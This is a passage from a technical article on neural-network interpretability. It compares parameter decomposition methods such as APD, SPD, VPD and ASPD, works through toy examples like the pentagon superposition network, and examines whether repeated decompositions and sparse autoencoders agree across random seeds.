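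The eight heads of the first layer can substitute for one another, so removing all of them does far more damage than removing each one separately would suggest. The sum of their curvatures correlated with the sum of the separate effects (0.71) but not with the joint effect (0.03). Measuring one component at a time therefore misses the redundancy that lets several circuits explain the same behaviour. Measuring the interaction between pairs did somewhat better, with a correlation of about 0.15 for pairs in the circuit and 0.05 for control pairs.

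These results also matter for susceptibilities, because Gordon and colleagues used a modified version of the same sampler on Pythia models of up to similar size. If their samples also left the region where predictions hold, some of the clusters' structure may come from networks that behave differently from the trained one.

### Nearby weights and distant ones

Sampling a region of weight space removes some arbitrary differences between equivalent networks. The networks with output weights (1, 3), (0, 5) and (2.5, 0) all compute 5·ReLU(x), but their neurons contribute different shares of the output. If only the output weights vary, all three have the same loss kernel, because the effect of changing an output weight does not depend on its starting value. If the input weights vary too, the shares affect the kernel, because the effect of changing an input weight depends on the output weight that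 follows it.

A region around one solution cannot reveal what a distant equivalent solution looks like, though. Consider

y = 5·ReLU(x) + 5·ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x + 10) − ReLU(−x − 10) − 10

This computes the same function as the original two-neuron network, but by the other description, 5|x| + x. The first two neurons give 5|x|, and the rest of the expression gives x. If we add two neurons that never fire to the original network, both have the same architecture. Suppose the data are 1, 2 and −2, and again only the output weights vary. The correlations between the losses then depend on how strongly the sampler favours low loss:

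| Pair of inputs | Original network | New network, weak preference for low loss | New network, strong preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.99 | Near 0 |
| 1 and −2 | 0 | 0.93 | Near 0 |

With a weak preference, the kernel correctly shows that positive and negative inputs share a neuron in the new network but not in the original, which is useful evidence about which of the two mechanisms a network has. With a strong preference, the three active neurons can adjust the three outputs independently, so the inputs look unrelated even though they still share neurons.

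Rewriting one solution can also change the results, because the sampler measures distance in the weights themselves. For example, neuron A of the original network can be rescaled from weights (2, 3) to (20, 0.3). With a weak preference for low loss, the same variation in its output weight then makes the covariance between the losses at 1 and 2 larger by a factor of 10,000. The correlation stays at 1, so the change doesn't appear in a normalised kernel, but it would appear in a comparison of raw values between components. Ji and colleagues reduced this problem by measuring each change relative to the typical size of the weights in the same matrix, but they still list their fixed choice of coordinates as a limitation.

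## How do parameter decomposition methods work, and where can they have several answers?

Parameter decomposition tries to divide a network's weights into mechanisms, whereas sampling the weights around a solution can only show which inputs rely on the same weights. It writes the weights of one trained network as a sum of parts, and looks for parts such that the network needs only a few of them on any one input. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) give the example of a network that has learned that the sky is blue. They expect a single direction in parameter space to hold this fact, even though it may involve many neurons in several layers. Removing the weights along this direction should change the output when the network uses the fact and leave it unchanged otherwise.

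Parameter decomposition methods look for parts with three properties. The parts should add up to the network's weights (faithfulness), as few as possible should be needed on each input (minimality), and each should span few layers and have low rank (simplicity). Parts that add up to different weights would not be faithful, even if those weights compute the same function.

### Many splits of one matrix

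Faithfulness alone settles very little. Take the 2 × 2 identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged. Two of the ways to write it as a sum of rank-one matrices are

[1 0; 0 1] = [1 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 1]

[1 0; 0 1] = [½ ½; ½ ½] + [½ −½; −½ ½]

With e₁ = (1, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1), the parts in the first line are e₁e₁ᵀ and e₂e₂ᵀ, which copy one coordinate each. The parts in the second line come from the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), and they copy what the two coordinates share and how they differ. Any two directions that are not parallel give a split like this, whether or not they are perpendicular.

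The data can favour one of these splits. The table shows how many parts each split needs per input:

| Inputs in the data | Split along (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Split along (1, 1) and (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiples of (1, 0) and of (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Multiples of (1, 1) and of (1, −1) | 2 | 1 |
| Inputs in all directions | 2 | 2 |

Minimality selects a different split in each of the first two rows, and in the third it does not choose between them.

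### Five features in two dimensions

Minimality can also favour more parts than a matrix's rank requires. The standard test case is a small network that receives five inputs, compresses them into two hidden numbers and tries to restore them:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Usually only one input is nonzero. Training then tends to arrange the five columns of W like the corners of a regular pentagon, so that each input has its own direction in the hidden plane. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

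W has rank 2, so two rank-one parts can add up to it. But a rank-one part can write in only one direction, and no two of the five columns are parallel. At most two columns can match the directions of the two parts, so the other three inputs need both parts. The average is therefore at least (1 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 2)/5 = 1.6 parts per input, compared with 1 for a decomposition into five parts, one for each column. Minimality counts the parts used on each input, so the larger total doesn't matter.

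Because of the ReLU, the other four parts can be removed without changing the output. If the columns have length 1, the dot product of column 1 with any other column is 0.31 or −0.81. With a bias of −0.31, the ReLU sets all four unwanted outputs to zero, whether or not the other columns are present.

The five directions overlap in the hidden plane, but the five parts do not overlap in parameter space, because each occupies its own column of a matrix with ten weights. A reply in the online discussion of *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* states the general rule that superposition lets a network represent more variables than it has dimensions, but does not let it have more circuits than weights.

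### Attribution-based decomposition (APD)

Attribution-based parameter decomposition, the method that Braun and colleagues introduced in January 2025, turns each of the three properties into a penalty:

1. The method starts with a set of parts, each as large as the whole network, and penalises the squared difference between their sum and the network's weights.
2. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each part affects the output. It runs the network with only the k highest-scoring parts and penalises any difference from the original output.
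3. It penalises the singular values of the parts in use, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches each of its main directions. Raising them to a power below 1 pushes the small ones to zero, which lowers the rank.

APD recovered the five columns of the pentagon network, but it is hard to use on large networks. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* lists three reasons. Every part takes as much memory as the network, gradients often give a poor estimate of the effect of removing a part, and researchers must choose k, the number of mechanisms in use, before they know what the mechanisms are.

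### Local loss landscape decomposition (L3D)

In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) decomposed gradients instead of weights. They reasoned that a network with many degenerate directions on the whole dataset should have even more on any subset of it, so some directions should matter only for some inputs.

For each input, the researchers take the network's output on another, randomly chosen input as a reference. They then compute the gradient of the distance between the two outputs with respect to the weights. Their method learns a set of low-rank directions in parameter space, a few of which are enough to reconstruct this gradient for any pair of inputs. On the pentagon network, it found five directions, nearly parallel to the original columns, with a reconstruction error of 19%. The researchers relate this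 error to interference between features that are active together.

These directions do not add up to the network's weights, and their signs are arbitrary, so the method might return a column or its negative. L3D shows how changing the weights would affect the network's response to particular inputs, not what the existing weights consist of. Moving far enough along one of its directions switched off a feature in the pentagon network, but Chrisman and colleagues warn that switching features off this way is harder when the loss has a more complicated shape.

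### Stochastic decomposition (SPD)

SPD, the June 2025 method, returned to splitting weights but replaced whole-network parts with subcomponents. Each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix within a single weight matrix, so it reads from one direction and writes to one direction. SPD also replaced the fixed number k with a learned score for each subcomponent on each input, called its causal importance. A score of 0 means that removing any fraction of the subcomponent should leave the output unchanged, and a score of 1 means that the whole subcomponent must be kept.

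During training, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between its score and 1, then compares the network's output with the original output. It trains the subcomponents and scores with four losses, which penalise differences between the sum of the subcomponents and the original weights, output errors when all matrices are masked in this way, output errors when one matrix is masked at a time, and high scores.

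On the pentagon network, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* started with 20 subcomponents. Five ended up matching the columns almost exactly in direction and length, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. On a second network, the method also recovered 40 features from ten dimensions. APD's parts were about 10% too short in both networks.

The researchers then inserted the 2 × 2 identity matrix between the network's two steps. APD failed on this network, while SPD found the five columns again and split the identity into two subcomponents. Nearly every input needs both subcomponents, so minimality does little to favour any particular pair. According to the paper, when subcomponents are always active together, their individual directions have no significance and only their sum matters.

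The two methods disagreed about another network, which uses 50 neurons to compute 100 functions of the form x + ReLU(x). Both split the neurons' input matrix into 100 parts, one for each function. APD also split the output matrix into about 100 parts, whereas SPD found 50 subcomponents that were active together and formed one part of rank 50. The SPD paper attributes APD's answer to a badly chosen k. But SPD also produced roughly one part per function when the penalty on importance was too strong. Many scores then fell far below 1 and the output errors rose, which is evidence against the split into 100 parts. Before they had this evidence, the researchers considered both answers possible.

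### Adversarial decomposition (VPD), step by step

In April 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues applied adversarial parameter decomposition to their language model with 67 million weights. Each training step works as follows.

1. **Split.** Each of the 24 attention and MLP matrices is written as W = Σ u·vᵀ + Δ. Every u·vᵀ is a subcomponent that reads the direction v and writes the direction u, and Δ is the remainder, which makes the sum exact. A matrix can have more subcomponents than its rank.
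2. **Score.** A separate transformer reads the activations that enter all 24 matrices and gives every subcomponent a causal importance g between 0 and 1 at every token. The remainder always gets 0.
3. **Mask.** Each subcomponent is multiplied by m = g + (1 − g)·r, where r can be any number from 0 to 1. If g = 1, the subcomponent stays whole. If g = 0, any fraction of it may disappear.
4. **Compare.** The model runs with the masked weights, and the method measures the KL divergence between its predictions and the original ones, which shows how far apart two probability distributions are. It does this for random values of r and for values found by an adversarial search, which adjusts r to make the error as large as possible.
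5. **Update.** Gradient descent adjusts the subcomponents and the scoring network to reduce a weighted sum of five losses.

| Loss | What it penalises | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | Output errors under random masks | Low scores for parts that the output typically needs |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Output errors under the worst masks the search finds | Low scores for parts that only work because they balance one another |
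| Importance minimality | The sum of the scores, each raised to a power p | High scores for everything |
| Frequency minimality | Use of the same part on many tokens, at a rate that rises with the number of tokens | Unrelated computations merged into one part |
| Remainder size | The squared weights in Δ | Computation left in the remainder |

The power p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. This raises the penalty on a score of 0.1 from 0.01 to 0.4, so the method has to push unneeded scores all the way to zero.

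The decomposition had room for 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 remained in use. An average token needed 205 of them, or 2.1%. Storing all the subcomponents takes about 121 million numbers, whereas APD would need about 280 billion numbers to store 9,972 parts, each the size of the decomposed matrices.

The scoring network's published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it scores. If the scores served as masks, a network of this size could compute much of the answer by choosing which parts to switch on. Bushnaq and colleagues note that training on such masks gives almost perfect reconstruction without showing that the parts capture the model's computation. In VPD the scores set only a lower limit on the masks, and the random and adversarial values of r determine the rest.

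Random masks are not enough. For example, suppose 1,000 parts have a score of 0, and half of them raise some quantity by 1 while the other half lower it by 1. The effects cancel when all the parts are present. Random masks typically leave an imbalance of about 9, but removing only the parts that lower the quantity leaves an imbalance of 500.

The same example shows how an adversarial search can be too strict. In a network with superposition, inactive circuits can each add a little noise that mostly cancels out. Counting all of them as important would defeat the purpose of the decomposition, but a search that can pick them individually for each input can always make their noise add up. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore evaluate a decomposition by applying the same choice of r to a whole batch of inputs, so that the search has to exploit a systematic flaw. During training they use a procedure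 that needs less compute and carries the values of r over from one batch to the next. They have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness a decomposition needs.

### A lookup table that passes a weaker test

Splitting neuron A's output weight into 3 + 7 − 7 showed that removing all the unimportant parts together is too weak a test. Bushnaq and colleagues give a more extreme example. For every input x in the dataset, we invent a part that reproduces the network's output on x by itself, and we call it important only on x. We then add a filler part, equal to the network's weights minus all the invented parts, and call it unimportant on every input. The parts add up to the weights, and each input needs only one part to produce the correct output. But this decomposition is just a table of memorised answers, so it doesn't show how the network computes them and can't be expected to work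 on new inputs.

The identity matrix in the pentagon network gives a small version. Let h₁ to h₅ be the five corners of the pentagon, each at distance 1 from the centre. The part hⱼhⱼᵀ returns hⱼ when the input is hⱼ, so each corner needs only one part, fewer than in the honest split into two. The five parts add up to 2.5 times the identity, so the filler is −1.5 times the identity. For the input h₁ = (1, 0):

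| Parts present | Output |
|---|---|
| The part for h₁ | (1, 0) |
| The parts for h₁ and h₂ | (1.10, 0.29) |
| All five parts, no filler | (2.5, 0) |
| All five parts and the filler | (1, 0) |

The first and last rows are correct, so removing all or none of the unimportant parts reveals no problem. The rows in between show that the parts interfere with one another. SPD and VPD also test such partial combinations, so they would have to score the interfering parts as important, and the table would lose its advantage.

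This requirement also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of parts explains the output on one input and another set explains it on a second input, the two sets together should still explain the output on both.

A small dataset may use only a small proportion of a model, which can let a decomposition write new computation into the rest. Christensen and Smith (2025) warn of this in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, where they applied SPD to GPT-2 small using only two sentences, one about the basketball player Kobe Bryant and one about the golfer Tiger Woods. To discourage this new computation, they masked a random selection of the decomposed layers at a time, so that the decomposed parts also had to work alongside original layers.

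### Several computations in one part

A rank-one subcomponent can still do more than one thing, because several rank-one matrices can sum to a rank-one matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a few subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the input's component along v was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative.

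The original two-neuron network shows why VPD needs a separate loss for this. Its output weights are (3, 4), and neuron A fires at x = 1 while neuron B fires at x = −2. The table compares three ways to split these weights, using just these two inputs and scores of 0 or 1:

| Split of (3, 4) | Parts in use at x = 1 | Parts in use at x = −2 | Importance total | Frequency total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
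| (3, 4) as one part | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3.17 |
| (3, 0) + (0, 4) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| (2.5, 5) + (0.5, −1) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6.34 |

Importance minimality penalizes the last row, the description 5|x| + x, but it scores the two detectors and a single merged part equally. The frequency loss multiplies the number of times n that a part is used by log₂(1 + n). The merged part is used twice, which gives 2 × 1.585 = 3.17, while the detectors are used once each, which gives 1 + 1 = 2. VPD's losses therefore favor the pair of detectors over both alternatives.

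Merging can involve many more circuits. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a theoretical network that runs 64 rank-one circuits through layers 21 neurons wide. Groups of eight circuits share their starting or target neurons, so the matrices in each group sum to one rank-one matrix.

They justify the frequency loss by description length. The more often a part is used, the more precisely we must record its weights to keep the total error on the dataset below a fixed limit. They are not confident this is the best penalty, and they know of no general measure of how simple a part's computation is.

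No penalty on frequency of use can separate circuits that are always used together. A commenter on the thread announcing the work by Bushnaq and colleagues made this point about circuits that act on every token of every prompt.

### Clustering and the parameter alpha

A mechanism may need several subcomponents, often from different matrices. VPD therefore has an optional last stage that groups subcomponents to minimise the cost

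Σ s·(log₂k + α·r)

The sum runs over the k groups, s is the number of tokens on which a group is used, and r is its rank. The term log₂k is the number of bits needed to identify one of the k groups, and α·r is the number needed to describe that group in full. Researchers choose α.

The two halves of the identity matrix are used on the same inputs, so merging them leaves one fewer part to name and nothing more to write out. They merge into the identity for any α, so the result doesn't depend on which pair training found, and clustering removes the ambiguity completely in this case.

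For subcomponents that are only sometimes in use together, the result depends on α. Bushnaq and colleagues derive a condition for two subcomponents that are used equally often. If c is the share of one's uses that coincide with the other's, merging lowers the cost when

α < c/(1 − c) · log₂(k)/2

With 10,000 groups, this gives:

| α | Smallest overlap at which two subcomponents merge |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13% |
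| 10 | 60% |
| 100 | 94% |

Two subcomponents that share half their uses would count as one mechanism at α = 1 and as two at α = 10. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully, and they rarely used clusters because the subcomponents were usually interpretable on their own. The clustering algorithm picks each merge at random from the best-scoring candidates, so two runs with the same α can produce different clusters.

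Clustering groups subcomponents based only on whether they are active on the same token. An induction head's query and key subcomponents may never be active on the same token, because the query acts on the current token and the key on an earlier one. The algorithm would then not group them, even though they belong together.

### Grounding the parts in activations (ASPD)

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (September 2026) propose a different way to choose among the possible splits. They argue that the weights alone do not determine which parts correspond to mechanisms the model uses, and that its internal activations supply the missing evidence.

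Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition, learns a set of features for the residual stream, with about 32 active per token. It pairs each feature with a rank-one part that is on only when the feature is active. One loss trains the features to reconstruct the stream, and another trains the active parts to reproduce the output of the matrix under study. Computing the second loss does not require a pass through the rest of the network, which makes the method practical for larger models. The researchers tested it on one matrix in each of three models, the largest of which, Qwen-3-8B, has about 8 billion weights.

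A language model acting as judge was shown four examples on which a part was active and one from a different part, and asked to find the odd one out. For the matrix from Gemma-2-2B, it succeeded 62% of the time with ASPD's parts and 20% of the time with VPD's, which is the rate expected from guessing. VPD's parts also overlapped much more in the tokens on which they were active (0.44, against 0.03 for ASPD's).

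However, ASPD has no loss that requires its parts to add up to the weights, and none that tests whether inactive parts can be removed in any combination. Cao and colleagues left out both losses after tests in which they had mixed or negative effects. Without them, the five-part lookup table for the identity matrix becomes an ideal solution, because each corner of the pentagon is a feature, only one part is active per input, and the output is always correct. VPD would instead give a single rank-two part.

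The decomposition into five parts is useful for seeing what the matrix does with each feature, and the single part of rank two for seeing what the matrix consists of. Testing whether a reader can make sense of the parts does not establish whether they are pieces of the original weights.

### Equivalent weights have matching decompositions

This result and the next are deductions from VPD's losses, not findings from the papers. Suppose we rewrite an attention head by a change of basis S, so that W_V becomes S·W_V and W_O becomes W_O·S⁻¹. Any decomposition of the original matrices, W_V = Σ u·vᵀ + Δ_V and W_O = Σ p·qᵀ + Δ_O, then gives a decomposition of the new ones:

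S·W_V = Σ (S·u)·vᵀ + S·Δ_V

W_O·S⁻¹ = Σ p·(S⁻ᵀ·q)ᵀ + Δ_O·S⁻¹

Under the same masks, the new head's masked value matrix is S times the old one, and its masked output matrix is the old one times S⁻¹. S cancels when the head multiplies them, so the two heads give the same output under every mask, random or adversarial, and the same scores are correct for both. Four of the five losses are equal, and applying S⁻¹ reverses the change, so the valid decompositions of the two heads match one to one.

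Matching parts read the same direction v from the residual stream and write the same direction p to it. The connection strength between a value part and an output part, q·u, also stays the same, because (S⁻ᵀ·q)·(S·u) = q·u. The same argument applies to query–key changes of basis, reordering neurons and heads, and rotations of the residual stream.

The exception is the penalty on the remainder. If S doubles every internal number, the penalty on Δ_V quadruples and the penalty on Δ_O falls to a quarter. Rotations leave both penalties unchanged. For other choices of S, the change in the penalties shrinks to zero as the remainder does. Training may still end at a different decomposition after the rewrite, because the scoring network and the optimiser depend on the raw numbers.

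So the exact symmetries add no ambiguity to the decomposition. This result does not extend to every change that preserves the function. In the network that computes 5·ReLU(x), changing the output weights from (1, 3) to (0, 5) leaves only the second neuron contributing to the output, and a decomposition of the weights should show that.

### Directions that the data never use

Suppose N is a matrix with Nx = 0 for every input x that a weight matrix receives, including inputs that arise only when earlier matrices are masked. We add N to one part, A, and subtract it from another, B. The sum of the parts does not change, and for any masks m_A and m_B,

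m_A·(A + N)·x + m_B·(B − N)·x = m_A·A·x + m_B·B·x

No masked output changes, so we cannot distinguish the two decompositions from the data. Such inert directions exist whenever the activations entering the matrix satisfy a linear relation with no constant term. The same argument applies to additions that write only in directions that no later layer responds to.

Limiting parts to rank one restricts this freedom, because A + N usually has a higher rank, but doesn't remove it. For example, a network might use a 2 × 6 matrix only once, to map six inputs to two hidden numbers. The matrix's first five columns are the corners of the pentagon, and its sixth column is zero. The sixth input is also zero in all the data. One decomposition has five parts, each of which multiplies one input by its corner.

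Now suppose every part also reads the sixth input, with weight t. The added sixth column is t·(h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + h₄ + h₅), which is zero because the corners of a regular pentagon cancel. The five parts still have rank one and add up to the matrix exactly. Every masked output, every score and all five of VPD's losses stay the same for any t. But the part that read only input 1 at t = 0 reads inputs 1 and 6 equally at t = 1. Its read direction has cosine similarity 0.71 with the original at t = 1 and 0.32 at t = 3. The five weights on the sixth input need not be equal and can vary in three independent ways, since they have to satisfy only two conditions, one for each hidden number.

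The data do not determine t. VPD's training does not shrink the subcomponents' weights, so t depends on the random starting values and the path of the optimiser. A penalty on the size of the parts, such as APD's, would favour t = 0. However, the penalty would also depend on the basis used inside a head, because changing the basis alters singular values, so it would replace one kind of arbitrariness with another. ASPD leaves more freedom than VPD because it does not require the parts to add up to the matrix, so all five weights on the sixth input can take any value. L3D largely avoids the problem because the gradients it reconstructs have no component along an inert input direction, but its directions do not split the weights into parts.

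The amount of freedom depends on the data. When Christensen and Smith decomposed GPT-2 small on two short sentences, the first layer's query matrix received at most a couple of dozen different 768-dimensional vectors, which leaves more than 700 inert directions. On a full training set, few directions are likely to be exactly inert, but activations often vary very little along some of them, and different splits along those directions give similar losses.

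## Do repeated decompositions of the same network agree?

Because of inert directions, different decompositions can have the same losses. To see how much this matters in practice, researchers can decompose one trained network twice, from different random starting values, and compare the parts. Weight-space symmetries alone cannot cause a mismatch in this test, because each run's parts and remainder must add up to the same weights.

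### Matching the parts

The order of the parts is arbitrary, so researchers have to match them between runs. They pair each part from one run with the part from the other run that has the highest cosine similarity to it, then average these similarities to get the mean maximum cosine similarity. This average is 1 if every part has a counterpart that points in the same direction. It does not depend on the lengths of the parts, and several parts can share one counterpart.

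We can treat a rank-one part uvᵀ as one long vector with the entries uᵢvⱼ. The dot product of two such vectors is (u·u′)(v·v′), and the length of each is the length of u times the length of v. So

cos(uvᵀ, u′v′ᵀ) = cos(u, u′) · cos(v, v′)

The similarity of two parts is the cosine between their write directions multiplied by the cosine between their read directions, so if both cosines are 0.7, the similarity is only 0.49. Reversing the signs of both u and v leaves a part unchanged, and it doesn't change the similarity either, because both cosines change sign and their product stays the same.

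A match score is only meaningful relative to the score that unrelated directions get by chance. In 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value, but the best match among 1,600 random candidates has a cosine of about 0.12.

### Two runs on a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues ran this test on their language model with 67 million weights. They also scored the untrained starting values as a baseline:

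| What the score compares | After training | At the start |
|---|---|---|
| Write directions | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Read directions | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Whole rank-one parts | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Clustered components | 0.32 | – |

The runs agree far more than chance would produce, but a typical part has no close counterpart. But the same average can come from quite different patterns. Suppose that 52% of the squared length of every read direction is the same in both runs and the rest is unrelated. The average similarity is then 0.52. It is also 0.52 if 45% of the parts match perfectly and the others match no better than at the start (0.13), since 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.13 = 0.52. In the second case, a researcher could trust almost half of the parts completely. Bushnaq and colleagues report only averages, which do not distinguish the two cases.

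Part of the mismatch could be harmless. If one run splits the 2 × 2 identity matrix along (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the other splits it along (1, 1) and (1, −1), the score is 0.5, although the parts add up to the same mechanism both times. The problem grows with rank, and two random perpendicular splits of a 50-dimensional identity would score only about 0.12. Clustering should remove this kind of mismatch, but it raised the score only from 0.28 to 0.32. Either most of the disagreement has another cause, or the clustering, which is partly random, differs between runs.

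Bushnaq and colleagues also scored transcoders, which replace an MLP with a wider layer in which only a few units are active at a time. Each unit's score compares single directions, so the comparable VPD scores are 0.48 and 0.52.

| Transcoder | Trained to reproduce each MLP's output | Trained to reproduce the model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| One per layer | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer (each unit writes to several layers) | 0.61 | 0.35 |

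Repeated runs of the same kind of transcoder agree much more when trained to match the network's internal vectors than when trained only on its final predictions. VPD, which also trains on the final predictions, agrees with itself slightly better than the transcoders trained that way. This suggests that the training target matters a lot for agreement. Bushnaq and colleagues' reason for not switching to the internal target is that perfect reconstruction of the hidden activations would include noise from superposition that has no effect on performance.

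They are unsure how much weight to give these scores. They like the idea of a single correct decomposition, but suspect that networks are more degenerate than that implies. Despite all of VPD's constraints, they write, there may be "an entire space of optimal parameter components" that are all faithful to the network. They therefore value faithfulness more than agreement between runs.

### Small networks with known parts

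In small networks, researchers can compare each run with the answer they expect. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* tests the pentagon network and its 40-feature counterpart, each with and without an identity matrix in the middle. In all four cases, the parts found had a mean maximum cosine similarity of 1.000 with the true columns. Runs that all recover the true columns agree with one another, and the paper reports that different random seeds gave the same result on the two networks without the identity matrix. So the losses can single out one answer, at least for a matrix whose columns each serve a different input.

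Results were less reliable for networks that spread the functions x + ReLU(x) over two or three MLP layers. The method could find the expected part for each function, but the outcome depended on the random seed. The paper suggests that some starting values were unfavourable. If so, the differences between seeds are training failures. They appeared in networks far simpler than a language model.

Software errors can also be mistaken for ambiguity. Under a strong importance penalty, SPD split a rank-50 matrix into about 100 parts. Bushnaq and colleagues later traced this split to a bug that let the importance scores become slightly negative.

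### Changing the number of available parts

A decomposition should also not depend on how many parts the researchers make available. Transcoders and sparse autoencoders often fail this test because of feature splitting, in which a larger version replaces one general unit with several narrower ones. Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD with half, one, two and four times the capacity of their main decomposition. VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 parts each time, with about the same sparsity and accuracy, whereas the number of transcoder units in use grew almost in proportion to the number available.

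They then looked for splitting directly by calculating the share of parts in a small decomposition that matched more than one part in a larger one. Two parts counted as a match if their output directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5. The share was 57.0% for transcoders with 4,000 and 32,000 units, and 2.7% for the smallest and largest VPD decompositions.

The 2.7% is weaker evidence against splitting than it looks, because a part with no match also counts as not split. Two sets of unrelated random directions would score close to 0%. Bushnaq and colleagues note that VPD's parts have low similarity across sizes, so many may have had no counterpart. The steady number of parts is better evidence against splitting, though two runs can find the same number of parts without finding the same parts. For example, the 2 × 2 identity can be divided into two parts in many ways.

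### Decomposing only what a few prompts use

Agreement was better in a narrower experiment by Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026). *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* splits only the weights that a model needs for chosen target inputs into parts, and puts the rest of each matrix into a remainder. On the target inputs, an adversary can remove any fraction of the remainder, so the parts have to produce the right output by themselves. On ordinary text, the remainder always stays in place and the parts are present too, so training discourages them from interfering there.

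Vigouroux and Sharkey applied this to the model that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed, targeting two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". Two runs with different seeds gave very similar read directions. The write directions also agreed well, though less so in the query and key matrices. They contrast this agreement with the scores of about 0.5 for the full decomposition.

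They also decomposed the model for each prompt separately. If the parts are real, the parts for both prompts together should be roughly the union of the parts for each. Of the 77 parts in the joint decomposition, 69 had a strong match:

| Matching decomposition | Parts |
|---|---|
| The numpy prompt only | 18 |
| The pandas prompt only | 19 |
| Both | 32 |
| Neither | 8 |

However, the task leaves little room for disagreement. The prompts are three tokens long and start with the same token, so they give each matrix at most five different vectors. The full decomposition also uses 1,708 parts on these inputs, about 22 times as many. Vigouroux and Sharkey explain that parts can merge when the target is narrow. If two parts in a matrix always read the same fixed amounts a and b from the data, they write a·u₁ + b·u₂, which a single part can write. So two seeds of one method agree, but two methods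 that share most of their losses describe the same computation with very different numbers of parts. The mechanism can therefore be identified only relative to the data used to separate its parts.

Editing gives separate evidence that the targeted parts are real. In a larger, 12-layer model, Vigouroux and Sharkey took two pairs of parts, each with one part specific to numpy and one to pandas, and swapped the write directions within each pair. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and its predictions on most other text hardly changed. The training had not optimised for this. When they decomposed the model on the two prompts alone, without ordinary text, removing any of the resulting parts badly damaged the model's predictions on other text.

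### Unstable features in a stable subspace

Researchers have studied disagreement between runs more thoroughly for sparse autoencoders. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on one MLP of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features were shared across seeds.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared individual features instead of using an overall score. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order, changing only the starting weights. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Longer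 training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Removing unstable features harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features.

However, the main directions spanned by one run's unstable features also accounted for most of the unstable features of other runs. The runs had found roughly the same subspace but different directions within it. To check that this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. Those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run.

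This doesn't establish that the same thing explains every unstable feature in GPT-2, and Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim it does. The shared subspace is also large, with an effective dimension of 59–65% of the full space, compared with about 80% for the stable features. Agreement on such a large subspace is a much weaker result than agreement on features.

The pentagon network also has several features in a plane, but SPD recovers each of them because each has its own input column in the weights, whereas an autoencoder is trained only on the resulting activations. The identity matrix in the middle of the network receives the same two-dimensional vectors but has no separate column for each feature, so its two parts can point in any pair of directions. Matrices deep inside a language model also receive mixed inputs, so we might expect them to be harder to split reproducibly than the toy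 results suggest.

A control experiment shows that agreement between runs carries some information. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, hardly any features were stable across runs, although automated tests still rated many of the features as interpretable.

### Four possible causes

**Poor optimisation.** Training may stop before it finds a good decomposition, and two poor decompositions can differ because each has its own errors. VPD's robustness figures make this plausible. An adversary chose which supposedly unimportant parts to remove, and Bushnaq and colleagues measured the KL divergence from the original model's predictions:

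| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A divergence of 0.83 means that the probabilities of the tokens the original model expects fall by a factor of about 2.3 on (geometric) average, and 40.2 corresponds to a factor of about 10¹⁷. Some parts with scores near zero are therefore not safe to remove in every combination. Bushnaq and colleagues do not want complete robustness, but they think substantially better robustness is achievable. Even random masks raise the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.84, which was the original model's loss after about 27% of its training. It is premature to claim that two such decompositions are equally faithful when neither passes the test well.

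**Inert directions.** Vigouroux and Sharkey saw inert directions when they decomposed the pentagon network with an identity matrix using only one of its five inputs. The weights for the other four inputs took arbitrary values, and unused parts kept nonzero weights for those inputs. In a language model, random starting values could persist along directions that the activations barely use. This would lower the similarity of the read directions without changing what the parts do. It can't be the whole explanation, because the write directions agree no better (0.48, against 0.52 for the read directions), so they would have to be similarly free to vary.

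A decomposition may score well on the losses but fail a better test. Vigouroux and Sharkey describe one way this could happen. They trained a small model to copy a number while randomly switching off one of its two attention layers, so it learned to copy with either layer alone. Minimising the number of important parts favours leaving out one of the two mechanisms, but doesn't determine which. Their decomposition missed many of the attention parts. They found preliminary signs of the same problem when they decomposed the language model for CSS, the code that sets the style of web pages.

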